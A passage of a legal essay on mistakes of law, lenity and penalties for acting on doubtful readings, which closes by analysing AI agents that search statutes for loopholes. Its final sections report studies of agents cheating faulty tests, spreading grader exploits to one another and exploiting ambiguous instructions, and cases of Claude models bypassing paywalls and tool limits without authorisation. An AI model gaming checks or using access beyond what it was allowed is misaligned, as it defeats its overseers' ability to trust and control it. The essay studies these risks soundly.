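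In *Some Realism*, Kahan answers that somebody always has to be trusted. Even a strict ban on stretching statutes would depend on officials being willing to respect it. He thinks that judges mostly share a sound sense of which acts deserve punishment, that prosecutors rarely charge people who have broken no serious moral norm, and that juries rarely convict them.

*Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), one of the cases Kahan himself discusses, shows the danger. South Carolina's courts had stretched a trespass statute to convict Black people who refused to leave a segregated lunch counter. The US Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the defendants could not have foreseen that reading. Kahan describes this as a conflict between regional norms about racial equality. But the state's judges presumably also thought they were enforcing decent behaviour, and the defendants needed protection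 because local officials agreed with one another.

Courts have also been readier to forgive the police for misreading the law. According to a summary in the New York Appellate Digest, *As Long as a Police Officer's Mistake Is "Objectively Reasonable"*, New York's highest court later held, in the case of a driver who had rolled through a stop sign, that an officer's reasonable mistake about the law does not invalidate a traffic stop. The stakes differ because the officer did not face prison, but Marrero could fairly have asked why his own mistake about the law did not excuse him.

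### Acts that are wrong only because prohibited

Kahan's reply about ordinary morality is weakest for acts that are wrong only because a legislature has prohibited them. Lawyers call such acts *malum prohibitum*, as opposed to *malum in se*, wrong in themselves. Nobody can work out from a sense of right and wrong whether a CB radio needs a licence or whether a family must withhold tax from the wages of a maid who comes once a week.

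Kahan accepts this. He writes that people legitimately rely on the exact terms of such laws and that extending them to past acts would be "just plain unfair". He also observes that society pays and respects lawyers who look for gaps in the tax code. He adds that courts often excuse mistakes about such laws. The Minnesota Supreme Court did so forty years after *King*. Juanel Anthony Mikulak had to register as a predatory offender when he entered a county, but thought he had a week to do it. MPR News' *When ignorance of the law is an excuse* (2017) reports that the court overturned his conviction because the statute applied only to people who "knowingly violate" it.

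Given that concession, the argument depends on distinguishing acts that are wrong only because a statute prohibits them from acts that offend against a moral norm. The *Marrero* dissenters discussed carrying the gun as the first kind of act, whereas Kahan took it to be the second. In 1994, the US Supreme Court wrote in another case that owning a gun is "usually licit and blameless conduct". Yeager (1998), in *Kahan on Mistakes*, broadly agrees with Kahan but objects that he never explains how to find the moral content of a law, and adds that borderline cases are very common. In his reply, Kahan declined to supply a theory. He said he had opinions on the hard cases, but that political organising, not "morally preachy" law review articles, would improve society. He would settle for judges who are open about the moral judgments they make.

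That may be a reasonable division of labour for a scholar, but it doesn't help somebody who has to decide what to do before a judge rules. Such decisions may also be common. Hopwood (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Interpretive Coin*, writes that Congress has passed more than a thousand criminal laws in forty years, many of them unclear. According to Hopwood, Congress often drafts these laws with the worst offenders in mind, so they also cover innocent conduct.

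Courts sometimes refuse to excuse ignorance of the law even where morality gives no guidance. Kahan can explain some of these refusals. A company that transports dangerous waste ought to expect rules about it, so its ignorance is itself a failing. That explanation is harder to apply to a medicine. Milton Fox ordered 100,000 tablets of ephedrine by post from another state. Ephedrine is an asthma drug that some states allowed shops to sell over the counter, but Idaho had listed it as a controlled substance in 1988, according to LexPlug's *State v. Fox*, a student case brief. In *State v. Fox* (1993), the Idaho Supreme Court held that Fox's ignorance of the listing was no defence. The size of the order suggests that he wasn't just treating his own asthma. But the crime required only that he knew he possessed the tablets, so the same rule would apply to a traveller who bought a single packet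 legally in another state and drove into Idaho with it.

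## How existing law treats people who act knowing the law is doubtful

Like most offences, Fox's required no knowledge of the law. But legislatures can make that knowledge part of a crime, and in some fields they have written separate rules for people who act while the law is unclear. Unlike lenity, these rules matter even after a court has rejected the reading that a person acted on. Some depend on what the person believed at the time, and others on how plausible the reading looked.

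### The pilot who stopped filing

John Cheek, an American Airlines pilot, filed no federal tax returns after 1979. By mid-1980 he was claiming sixty withholding allowances, so the airline took far too little tax out of his pay. He had attended seminars run by a group that thought the tax system unconstitutional. Prosecutors charged him with wilfully failing to file returns and wilfully trying to evade tax. Cheek testified that he sincerely believed he was acting lawfully. The judge told the jury that a misunderstanding of the law was a defence only if it was reasonable. The jury convicted him, although at least two jurors wrote notes saying they thought he was sincere.

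In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to tell jurors that a misunderstanding of tax law had to be reasonable to be a defense. In criminal tax statutes, "willfully" means voluntarily and intentionally violating a known legal duty. Someone who honestly believes that a duty does not exist does not know of it, however foolish the belief. If Cheek really thought that the tax code did not treat wages as income, he was not guilty. The Court attributed this exception to the usual rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse to the complexity of tax law, which leaves even people who want to comply unsure of what they owe.

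A jury may still treat the foolishness of a belief as evidence that the defendant never held it. In Cheek's case, the jury could consider that a lawyer had told him courts considered the argument about wages frivolous, and that judges had rejected similar arguments in four civil cases he was involved in.

Cheek's other argument, that the tax laws were unconstitutional, did not help him. The Court reasoned that someone who argues this has understood the duty and decided it is invalid. Cheek could have paid the tax and sued for a refund, as Thompson/Center did, or gone to the Tax Court without paying first. Because he ignored the duty instead, he "must take the risk of being wrong", even if his constitutional argument had some merit.

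Someone who knows that the law is doubtful may neither know of a legal duty nor believe in good faith that he or she is complying. Suppose a taxpayer thinks there is an even chance that a certain payment counts as income, and leaves it off the return. The taxpayer can hardly know of a duty that may well not exist, which suggests an acquittal. But the Ninth Circuit's *22.6 Willfully Defined*, a model jury instruction based on *Cheek*, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant had no good-faith belief that he or she was complying with the law. Prosecutors might be able to prove that here, because seeing an even chance of compliance is not much of a belief that one is complying.

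### Cheques for less than $10,000

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000. Banks had the same duty. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two cheques, but gave up when they heard that the bank would have to file a report.

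In 1986, Congress made it a crime to "structure" transactions, which means splitting them up to evade the reports banks must file. But the criminal penalty applied only to people "willfully violating" the ban. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether prosecutors must prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, or only that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them.

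In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a person could be convicted of structuring, or splitting up cash transactions to avoid a bank's reporting requirement, only if he knew it was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that people may split up their cash without suspecting that this is a crime. For example, a shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to make a tax audit less likely, and someone else might fear that news of a large deposit would attract burglars. She also cited an 1873 case about a law that required a two-cent stamp on cheques for $20 or more, in which the Court had said that a person could lawfully avoid the duty by writing two cheques for $10. The Treasury had considered requiring banks to tell customers that structuring was illegal, but had dropped the idea.

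Ginsburg called the statute clear, although ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question had read it differently. She added that if the statute were ambiguous, the Court would apply lenity, and she cited *McBoyle*. So lenity can also help decide how much a defendant must have known about the law. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought Ratzlaf had no reason to complain about lack of notice, because anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions.

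Within nine months, Congress sided with the dissent and removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring, effective 23 September 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the reporting requirement. Between the ruling and the amendment, they had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not gathered evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. People already convicted filed many petitions.

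The amended statute is an exception to Holmes's principle that people may deliberately go as near to a legal line as they can. A person may deposit $9,500, but not in order to stay below the reporting threshold. Kahan would leave the law's limits uncertain to discourage loophole-seeking, whereas Congress used a precise rule about the person's purpose. This is clearer, but it is harsh on Ginsburg's shopkeeper, because the amendment adopted the reading that the government had admitted would make her a criminal.

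Neither decision helps the employee at the database much. The computer statute requires intentional access, not a wilful violation of the law, so misunderstanding the statute is normally no defence. The law makes an exception for people whom officials have misled, but the employee, like Marrero, could not point to any official who had misinterpreted the statute.

### A safe harbour for reasonable readings?

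Two civil cases deal more directly with people who choose among several possible readings. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to notify a customer when a credit report leads to an "increase in any charge" for insurance. The insurer Safeco sent no notices to new customers, reasoning that a first quotation can't be an increase because there is no earlier price to compare it with.

In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reading but still ruled for the company. The customers wanted damages that the Act allows only for wilful violations, which in civil law usually include reckless ones. The Court held that Safeco had not been reckless, because its reading had some basis in the text and the trial judge had accepted it. No appeals court had yet ruled on the question, and the only guidance from the Federal Trade Commission was an informal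 staff letter.

The Court went further in a footnote. It wrote that when the text and the available guidance allow more than one reasonable reading, companies that follow one of them are not knowing or reckless violators, "whatever their subjective intent may have been". This seemed to protect even a company that thought its reading was wrong, as long as its lawyers could later show that a reasonable person might have accepted it.

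The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, applied this idea to two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway. The False Claims Act punishes anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for government money, and it lets private people sue in the government's name. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, often limited what they paid for a drug to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. In 2006 Walmart began selling a month's supply of many drugs for $4, and the two chains started to match such prices. According to the people who sued them, the chains kept reporting their higher list prices to these programmes. Safeway, for example, charged $10 in 94 per cent of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, but apparently reported prices as high as $108.

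The Seventh Circuit ruled for SuperValu and Safeway because "usual and customary" could plausibly refer to the list price. It would consider what a company had believed only if no reasonable reading supported its conduct. Yet there was evidence that both chains knew the phrase meant the discounted price. A company that managed drug benefits had told them so in 2006. SuperValu executives described their discount programme in emails as a "stealthy approach", and Safeway told employees to match Walmart's prices but not to put this in writing to the stores.

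In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Seventh Circuit's approach. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that whether a defendant acted "knowingly" under the False Claims Act depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim. A company acts knowingly if it knows the claim is false, suspects it is false and avoids finding out, or is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false and submits it anyway. This holds even if other people might have made an honest mistake about the same words.

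Thomas gave the example of a driver who passes a sign requiring "reasonable speeds", in a passage quoted in BenefitsPRO's *Whistleblower attorneys hail high court ruling in drug reimbursement case* (2023). A police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 miles per hour is unreasonable, and the other cars are going 48. If the same officer later stops him, the driver can hardly argue that somebody else might have thought the sign allowed 80.

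Within days, the government used the decision against the insurer Cigna, which had asked a court in Tennessee to dismiss a claim partly because some of the rules on reporting diagnoses were ambiguous. The government replied in its *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023), quoting Thomas, that "facial ambiguity alone" does not prevent a finding that a company knew its claims were false.

Thomas distinguished *Safeco* because it concerned a different statute with a different mental requirement. He also denied that *Safeco* had created a purely objective safe harbour. That is hard to reconcile with the footnote in *Safeco*, which says fairly plainly that bad faith does not matter if the reading is reasonable. The difference between the statutes probably better explains why the two cases treat bad faith differently. Thomas described the False Claims Act as largely a law against fraud, and a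 person's honesty naturally matters under such a law.

The pharmacies' case was relatively easy because, on the evidence the Court had to assume was true, they thought their claims were false. At the hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh had asked about a company that sees three readings of the law, one safe, one somewhat aggressive and one very aggressive. The company chooses the very aggressive reading because it still thinks it is reasonable, and the courts later disagree. As SCOTUSblog reported, the decision left his question open.

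The planner who expects to win 52.5 per cent of the time is in a similar position to Kavanaugh's company. A 47.5 per cent chance of being wrong is surely a substantial risk, so the dispute would be over whether the planner was justified in taking it. A pharmacy that must report some price to get paid has a better excuse for guessing than one that looks for a reading that lets it charge more. A company that tells the government which reading it has used is not concealing anything.

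### From civil cases to criminal ones

*Safeco* and *SuperValu* concern what should happen to a defendant whose reading was wrong, not whether a court should apply lenity. They are also poor guides to the mental element of other offences. The Congressional Research Service (2023) points out that the Court in *SuperValu* told courts to read each mental requirement in the context of its own statute. In *Safeco*, the Court warned that the same word can mean different things in civil and criminal law. In a criminal statute, "willfully" usually covers only knowing violations, and recklessness requires that the defendant was actually aware of the risk. A company like Safeco might therefore have an even stronger defence in a criminal case if the crime required wilfulness, though many crimes, including Fox's, do not.

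The civil cases do show that whether a text is ambiguous is a separate question from whether the defendant was honest. A court can find the words unclear and still hold that the defendant knew what they meant. Prosecutors who have to prove wilfulness can use the same sort of evidence, such as a warning from an official or an email about keeping something quiet.

### One oven, three standards

Tax law has the most developed rules for acting on doubtful readings of the law, since taxpayers have to file a return every year whether or not the law is clear. The Internal Revenue Code and the Treasury's regulations rank the positions taxpayers take by how well the law supports them.

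A position has a *reasonable basis* if it rests on legal authority and is significantly better than merely arguable. It has *substantial authority* if the authorities supporting it carry substantial weight compared with those against it. The highest standard, *more likely than not*, requires a greater than 50 per cent chance of success. The regulations give no percentages for the other two, but tax advisers commonly estimate reasonable basis at about 20 per cent and substantial authority at about 40 per cent.

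Suppose a baker has a brick oven built into the wall of her shop. She deducts the whole cost this year as equipment, although the oven may count as part of the building, in which case she would have to spread the cost over decades. The deduction cuts her tax for the year from $80,000 to $60,000. The Internal Revenue Service later challenges it and wins. She owes the missing $20,000 with interest, however good her argument was. The standards determine only whether she also pays a penalty of 20 per cent of the missing tax, or $4,000.

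If her position had substantial authority, she owes no penalty, even if she didn't disclose it. If it had only a reasonable basis, she avoids the penalty only if she disclosed it, usually on a form attached to the return. If it was merely arguable, disclosing it does not protect her from the penalty.

The accountant who prepared her return faces a separate penalty of $1,000 or half the fee for the work, whichever is greater, so a $3,000 fee would mean a $1,500 penalty. For an ordinary deduction, the accountant needs the same level of support as the baker. The standard is stricter for tax shelters, which are arrangements with tax avoidance as a significant purpose. It must have been reasonable for the accountant to believe that the position was more likely than not correct.

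| Support for the position | Ordinary deduction, not disclosed | Ordinary deduction, disclosed | Accountant, if it is a tax shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merely arguable | Both pay a penalty | Both pay a penalty | Pays a penalty |
| Reasonable basis | Both pay a penalty | Neither pays | Pays a penalty |
| Substantial authority | Neither pays | Neither pays | Pays a penalty |
| More likely than not | Neither pays | Neither pays | Does not pay |

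If the baker herself had used a tax shelter, neither substantial authority nor disclosure would automatically protect her. Both she and the accountant can still try to show that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith.

The regulations also rule out the bad man's way of estimating risk, since the chance that nobody will audit the return does not count towards substantial authority or a reasonable basis. The taxpayer's own belief that there is substantial authority and a private lawyer's opinion do not count either, although the opinion may help to show good faith. Statutes, regulations and court decisions do count.

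Disclosure is a sensible answer to some of Kahan's worries. It lets an honest taxpayer act on a doubtful reading while alerting the government to it, so the reading is less likely to succeed just because nobody noticed it. A taxpayer who wants more certainty can sometimes ask the Internal Revenue Service for a ruling in advance. Nam points out that taxpayers who lose a civil dispute can avoid criminal penalties by paying what they owe.

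Few criminal statutes offer anything like this. A person who tells the police about a plan of doubtful legality may get a warning, but ordinarily won't get a ruling on whether it is legal.

### What a lawyer may say

The baker can also ask a lawyer. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(d), which most states have adopted in some form, forbids a lawyer to advise or help a client to do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. But the lawyer may discuss the legal consequences of any plan and help the client make a good-faith effort to find out what a law means or whether it is valid.

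In 2019 a lawyer could therefore have told the employee that judges disagreed about the computer statute, estimated the odds and explained how lenity might affect them. Nobody knew then whether the search was a crime, so the rule would not clearly have prevented the lawyer from recommending the search. A knowledge requirement is a weak limit when the law is unsettled, because a lawyer who thinks a plan is probably criminal does not quite know that it is.

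The commentary on the rule distinguishes analysing questionable conduct from recommending ways to commit a crime with impunity. So a lawyer may explain that the statute might not cover a search, but may not suggest how to erase the record of it. Another model rule lets lawyers raise moral as well as legal considerations, and a good lawyer would probably ask why the employee wants the records.

A lawyer's approval gives the client only limited protection. *Reconsidering the Mistake of Law Defense* (Meese and Larkin, 2012) cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the oil executive Harry Sinclair, who had refused on his lawyers' advice to answer a Senate committee's questions. It also cites a 1973 case in which the Court held that a company accused of polluting a river should have had the chance to show that official regulations had misled it. Legal advice helps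 a defendant more when the crime requires wilfulness. According to a footnote in *Ratzlaf*, relying on such advice in good faith may show that the defendant did not intend to break the law.

If a lawyer's mistaken opinion always protected the client, people could shop for lawyers willing to write one. But the present rule is harsh on someone who honestly asks an expert and gets a wrong answer, particularly since people are expected to find out what the law requires.

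### Honest believers and good arguments

Most of these rules work more like Nam's proposed excuse than like lenity. The baker still owes the tax, and Safeco would still have owed compensation for any actual harm if its customers had proved negligence. Both avoid only the extra penalty for people who knew better, took too great a risk or had too weak an argument.

The rules conflict over whether a person's belief or the quality of the argument should matter. *Cheek* protects a taxpayer who honestly holds an absurd belief, but the same belief would not give the baker a reasonable basis for her deduction, so she could be innocent of tax evasion and still owe the $4,000 penalty. She avoids that penalty if she has substantial authority, even if she privately expects to lose. But a respectable argument does not protect a pharmacy that thinks its claim is false.

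A test of belief can reward people who avoid learning the law, which is why the False Claims Act also covers those who suspect the truth and refuse to check. A test of the argument's quality is easier to apply, but favours people who can pay for research. Disclosure reduces both problems, because it leaves less room for dishonesty and gives somebody else a chance to object. The employee at the database has no form for disclosing a doubtful search. The closest equivalent is to ask the employer, who could remove the doubt by authorising the search but would probably refuse.

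## Why searching for ambiguities at scale changes the problem

The baker with the brick oven wanted to take one deduction and the employee at the database wanted to run one search, and each came across an ambiguity in the law that affected that plan. An AI agent could work in the opposite direction by reading a whole criminal code, listing the provisions that have more than one reasonable reading, and then choosing a plan to fit one of them.

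*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a thought experiment in which the security researcher Bruce Schneier gives an AI all the world's financial information, laws and regulations and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected "all sorts of novel hacks", some too complicated for people to notice. The word "legally" would restrain such an agent much less if it treated lenity as permission, because many doubtful acts would then count as legal.

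Five things change when an agent searches for ambiguities. The evidence is mostly indirect, because none of the experiments below tested an agent on the wording of a real criminal statute. The closest experiment used an invented tax rule. The others used ambiguous requests, simplified court procedure, an invented town's labour laws and instructions for programming tasks.

### Agents that have read the case law

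Most joggers have not heard of lenity, and some stay out of the park as a result. But developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including court opinions and lawyers' commentary on them. An AI agent planning ahead therefore lacks the partial acoustic separation that Dan-Cohen described, in which the public is largely unaware of the rules addressed to judges.

Kolt notes that some US federal judges have used AI to research case law and draft opinions. The same model could therefore help both the public and judges interpret the law, two groups that Dan-Cohen's thought experiment places in separate sealed chambers.

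An experiment with programming agents suggests that learning how officials, or in this case an automatic checker, will judge its work can lead an agent to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly. Some agents also read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. This sentence described how the checker made its decisions but did not permit cheating. Of the 68 agents that read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that did not read it.

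In Dan-Cohen's terms, the sentence had a conduct side effect. The comparison is imperfect because the agents that read the sentence worked alone and the others worked in teams, but agents working alone without the sentence cheated only 7 per cent of the time. A bigger problem with the analogy to lenity is that the instructions were clear. These agents broke a plain rule after learning that the checker would let the violation pass, which is worse than acting on a doubtful rule.

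Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, found a similar effect when language models played 10,000 ordinary people. Each had a chance to shoplift, attack somebody with a bottle in a bar or take part in the sex trade, and the researchers varied what the models read about punishment. In the simulation of one country, crime rose sharply when the models read that people rarely get in trouble, and fell to zero when they read that serious consequences were likely. This shows that information about what officials do can change a model's choices, but because the models were imitating people, it does not show how an agent would go about its own task.

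Singer objected that the public's ignorance favoured lawyers and experienced offenders, so it may be good that this ignorance is disappearing. If anyone can ask an AI how courts read an ordinance, the harmless jogger can learn that running is allowed. But a person who wants to do roughly what the city was trying to prevent gets the same answer.

Nam's argument about the two drivers also becomes more worrying, because it depends on drivers who read court opinions, and an agent trained on the case reports has read about both Joe and Steve.

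Such an agent may still misunderstand lenity. Short summaries tend to reduce the rule to "ambiguity favours the defendant" and leave out how rarely it decides a case. An agent that has learned only the short version will be overconfident in the same way as the employee.

### When a search costs almost nothing

In general terms, the value of a search like the one Kahan describes is

value = p × (b − q × F) − c

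where p is the chance of finding something (0.5 in Kahan's example), b is the benefit of acting on it (40), q is the chance that the reading is wrong (0.2), F is the expected penalty for an illegal act and c is the cost of the search (5). With those numbers, F had to exceed 150 to deter the search. If an agent searches for nothing, c disappears and F has to exceed 200.

A legislature could cope with that by raising penalties by a third. The number of searches that become worthwhile is harder to cope with. At an expected penalty of 100, acting on an ambiguity is worth 20, so a person who pays 5 per search will look only where the chance of finding one is above 25 per cent. If a search costs 0.01, a chance of one in 2,000 is enough. Searching then becomes worthwhile even in fisheries regulations and licensing rules that no person would study for this purpose.

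The gains also add up. Each free search is worth 10 on average at a penalty of 100, so searching 1,000 provisions is worth 10,000 if each loophole brings a separate gain. If the agent wants only one way to do one thing, ten searches give it a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one, and it will probably find several. It can then pick the reading it is surest of, which makes penalties less effective. In this table the benefit stays at 40:

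| How sure the agent is of its reading | Expected penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 200 |
| 90% | 400 |
| 95% | 800 |
| 99% | 4,000 |

Penalties high enough to deter the agent would be far too harsh for a person who made an honest mistake about the same statute.

The calculation assumes that agents can spot ambiguities and will use them. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested this by giving models a goal and a request that conflicted with it. In one test, the model had a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and instructions to keep as many as possible while complying with the user. The user then asked for "some" of them. Handing over one ring complies only technically, because people who ask for some rings usually want more than one. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, gave away a single object in 318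 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it always answered correctly. It generally gave away one object even from a stock of 10,000, and the price of the objects made no difference.

Another test used an invented tax rule that set a rate of 30 per cent for anyone who lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and 10 per cent for everyone else. The client has donated to charity but is unmarried and lives in New York. The client pays 30 per cent if the charity condition stands alone, but 10 per cent if it applies only to people in Texas. The researchers also swapped the two rates, so a model could get the lower rate both times only by changing how it read the same words.

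The larger commercial models tended to choose the cheaper reading, though none did so consistently. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it most. When the rule was clear, it accepted the higher rate more than 99 per cent of the time. The employee at the database has roughly the same attitude, obeying clear rules and taking advantage of unclear ones.

The tax result is hard to interpret because the models often thought the government wanted the client to pay less. Some reasoned that high taxes would reduce economic activity, so they may have been trying to follow the rule's purpose. But the models also exploited ambiguity in a card game, where they correctly predicted that their opponent wanted them to score fewer points. All of these models are now old, and their instructions gave them the conflicting goal. Choi and colleagues therefore show that models can exploit an ambiguity when they have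 a reason to, but not that models search for ambiguities.

Some agents have worked around restrictions without anyone authorising it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude models accessed data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that in one case, Claude requested a token for a dashboard and obtained vote counts that are normally for sale. The counts were public totals, not voters' records, and Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the incidents minimal.

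These incidents concern limits that website owners and engineers had set, not readings of a statute. But the vote-count case comes close to the question *Van Buren* left open. If a server gives a token to anyone who asks, people could reasonably disagree about whether the data behind it was off limits.

An agent can also search by trial and error. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a lawsuit in which two programs choose among thirteen moves, such as requesting documents, offering a settlement or asking the judge to penalise the other side. A program trained on 300 practice cases won 74 per cent of the time, counting a settlement as half a win. The language model GPT-4o won 43 per cent of the time, and a simple hand-written strategy won 25 per cent. In one simulated case, a party followed the rules at every step while it kept requesting documents in amounts small enough to avoid a penalty,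 and made settlement offers in between as the other side's costs rose.

This is a stylised model of civil procedure with no real cases in it, and some of the results are weak. The trained program predictably learned to burden its opponent, because Badhe rewarded it for doing so. When every strategy played every other, the trained program had an advantage only over the hand-written one, which it had practised against. Badhe writes that stricter judges reliably reduced the abusive tactics, but the average scores for such tactics barely moved, from 24.6 with the most lenient judge to 25.7 with the strictest. The method is the useful part, because a program can fight 300 simulated cases to find out what judges will tolerate before it files anything, which no human litigant can do.

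Easy searching helps honest people too. An agent could have given the researchers who wanted to create fake accounts the possible readings of the computer statute, with the arguments for each, in minutes. Any measure that makes searching hard again would hurt people like them as well as loophole-seekers.

### Why the best-looking reading disappoints

An agent that compares many readings and acts on the most promising one tends to overestimate that reading's chance of success. Suppose it has 100 readings, each with a 55 per cent chance of being upheld by a court. The agent has to estimate this figure, and its estimates have a standard error of 10 percentage points. About two thirds of them fall between 45 and 65 per cent, but a few are much too high by chance. The highest of 100 such estimates is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the reading the agent picks looks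 about 80 per cent likely to succeed.

With a benefit of 40 and an expected penalty of 100, the agent expects 40 − 0.2 × 100 = +20. In fact the reading fails 45 per cent of the time, so the plan is worth 40 − 0.45 × 100 = −5. The estimates were right on average. The agent went wrong by picking the highest one, and the more readings it compares, the more it overestimates:

| Readings compared | How likely the best one looks | What the agent expects | What it really faces |
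|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | −5 | −5 |
| 10 | 70% | +10 | −5 |
| 100 | 80% | +20 | −5 |
| 1,000 | 87% | +27 | −5 |

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article. It can affect anyone who uses uncertain estimates to choose among many options, such as a company that picks the project with the highest forecast profit.

Legal readings seem especially prone to it. A reading often looks good because the person judging it has overlooked something, such as a related provision of the kind that decided *Thonesavanh*. An agent that ranks 100 readings by how promising they look will tend to place the ones that rest on its own oversights near the top.

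In practice, some readings are better than others, and a search can find the better ones. Suppose the true chances also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points around the same average of 55. The best-looking of 100 readings then appears about 90 per cent likely to succeed but really has about a 73 per cent chance. Acting on it is worth about +13, which is less than half of the +30 the agent expects but still a gain.

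An agent can also correct for the optimiser's curse by moving each estimate towards the average, as Smith and Winkler recommend. In the example where all the readings are equally good, the right correction takes every estimate back to 55 per cent, and the agent does nothing. But it is hard to know how large the correction should be. Weather forecasters can check thousands of forecasts against what happened the next day. Courts rule on very few of the readings an agent might consider, and those few are untypical because somebody thought them worth the cost of a lawsuit.

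Keeping a record of the estimates also has a legal drawback. Where an offence depends on what the defendant knew, as in *SuperValu*, a log containing an estimate of 55 per cent for a reading would be good evidence that the agent's operator was aware of the risk, at least if the operator had read the log.

### Many copies of the same mistake

A person's mistake about a statute usually affects only that person's acts. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent, and they may all act on the same reading before any court considers it. The researchers who sued over the computer statute waited four years for a ruling. In that time, a person who does a doubtful act once a month does it 48 times, while a thousand copies that each do it daily do it nearly 1.5 million times. If the court then chooses the broad reading, all of those acts were crimes, but if it applies lenity, none were, and the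 legislature can prohibit only later ones.

Copies of an agent also tend to make the same mistakes. If 1,000 people each work out a different reading with a 55 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, about 450 of them will be wrong. If 1,000 copies of an agent share one reading with the same chance of being right, there is a 45 per cent chance that all of them are wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but courts and victims would find it much harder to cope with 1,000 at once.

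Kolt expects this kind of uniformity among agents that write and interpret law, because developers are likely to build them on a few models. Even agents that look unrelated may therefore behave alike. The same reasoning applies to agents that plan around the law.

Agents can also learn a trick from one another. In Vaid's experiments, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which the system did not label any work as accepted, and planted one cheater in each. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, but only 2 per cent of the others did.

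Google DeepMind researchers saw something similar in a swarm of agents working on proofs. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader and shared it through a common library. This helped the swarm clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents resisted by exposing fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

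An accepted cheat is a little like an acquittal, in that both show others what they can get away with. Vaid's results suggest that this effect is hard to undo. When agents read in the shared record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent still copied the cheat, down from 96 per cent. Warnings worked much better if they came early. After an honest agent's warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it was labelled as accepted.

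These experiments again involved clear rules about code, so a doubtful reading of a statute might spread less easily or more easily. It might spread more easily because an agent can adopt it without breaking a plain instruction. Some results were reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Seeing an accepted cheat also had little effect on an agent's successors. When fresh agents took over a new problem with only their predecessors' notes, 39 per cent cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if it had not.

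A developer who finds that an agent acts on a bad reading can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with 1,000 independent offenders. But somebody has to notice the bad reading first, and a company that profits from it may not see it as a problem.

### Gaps stay open for years

Legislatures can act quickly when they know about a gap, as Congress did after *Ratzlaf* and *Santos*, but in both cases the Supreme Court had just publicly identified the gap. Getting a ruling often takes much longer. Ten years passed between Marrero's arrest and the final ruling in his case. Congress can also be slow to act after a ruling, and it took fourteen years to respond to *McBoyle*. If nobody notices what an agent is doing, as Schneier feared, no prosecutor will bring a case that could prompt the legislature to fix the gap.

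Finding gaps faster leaves more of them open unless repairs speed up too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people find two usable gaps a year and each stays open for four years. About eight gaps are then open at any time. If agents find 200 a year and repairs still take four years, about 800 are open. To get back to eight, courts and legislatures would have to close each gap in about two weeks.

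Wang and colleagues simulated a contest of this kind. A company and three workers live in an isolated town that starts with no laws, and a language model makes everyone's decisions, including those of the judges and the legislature. The company tries to increase its profits by cutting wages or spending less on safety. The workers' first lawsuits achieve nothing because there is no law to apply. In the second month the legislature starts to close the gaps, and the company moves on to whatever is still allowed. The researchers call this a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic.

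The simulation only partly supports the worry about slow repairs. Once the legislature had dealt with the most common gaps, the workers' welfare settled at a higher level, averaging 67.5 on the study's scale, compared with 58.8 in a town that never had laws. The researchers ran each version only six times and the results varied considerably, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

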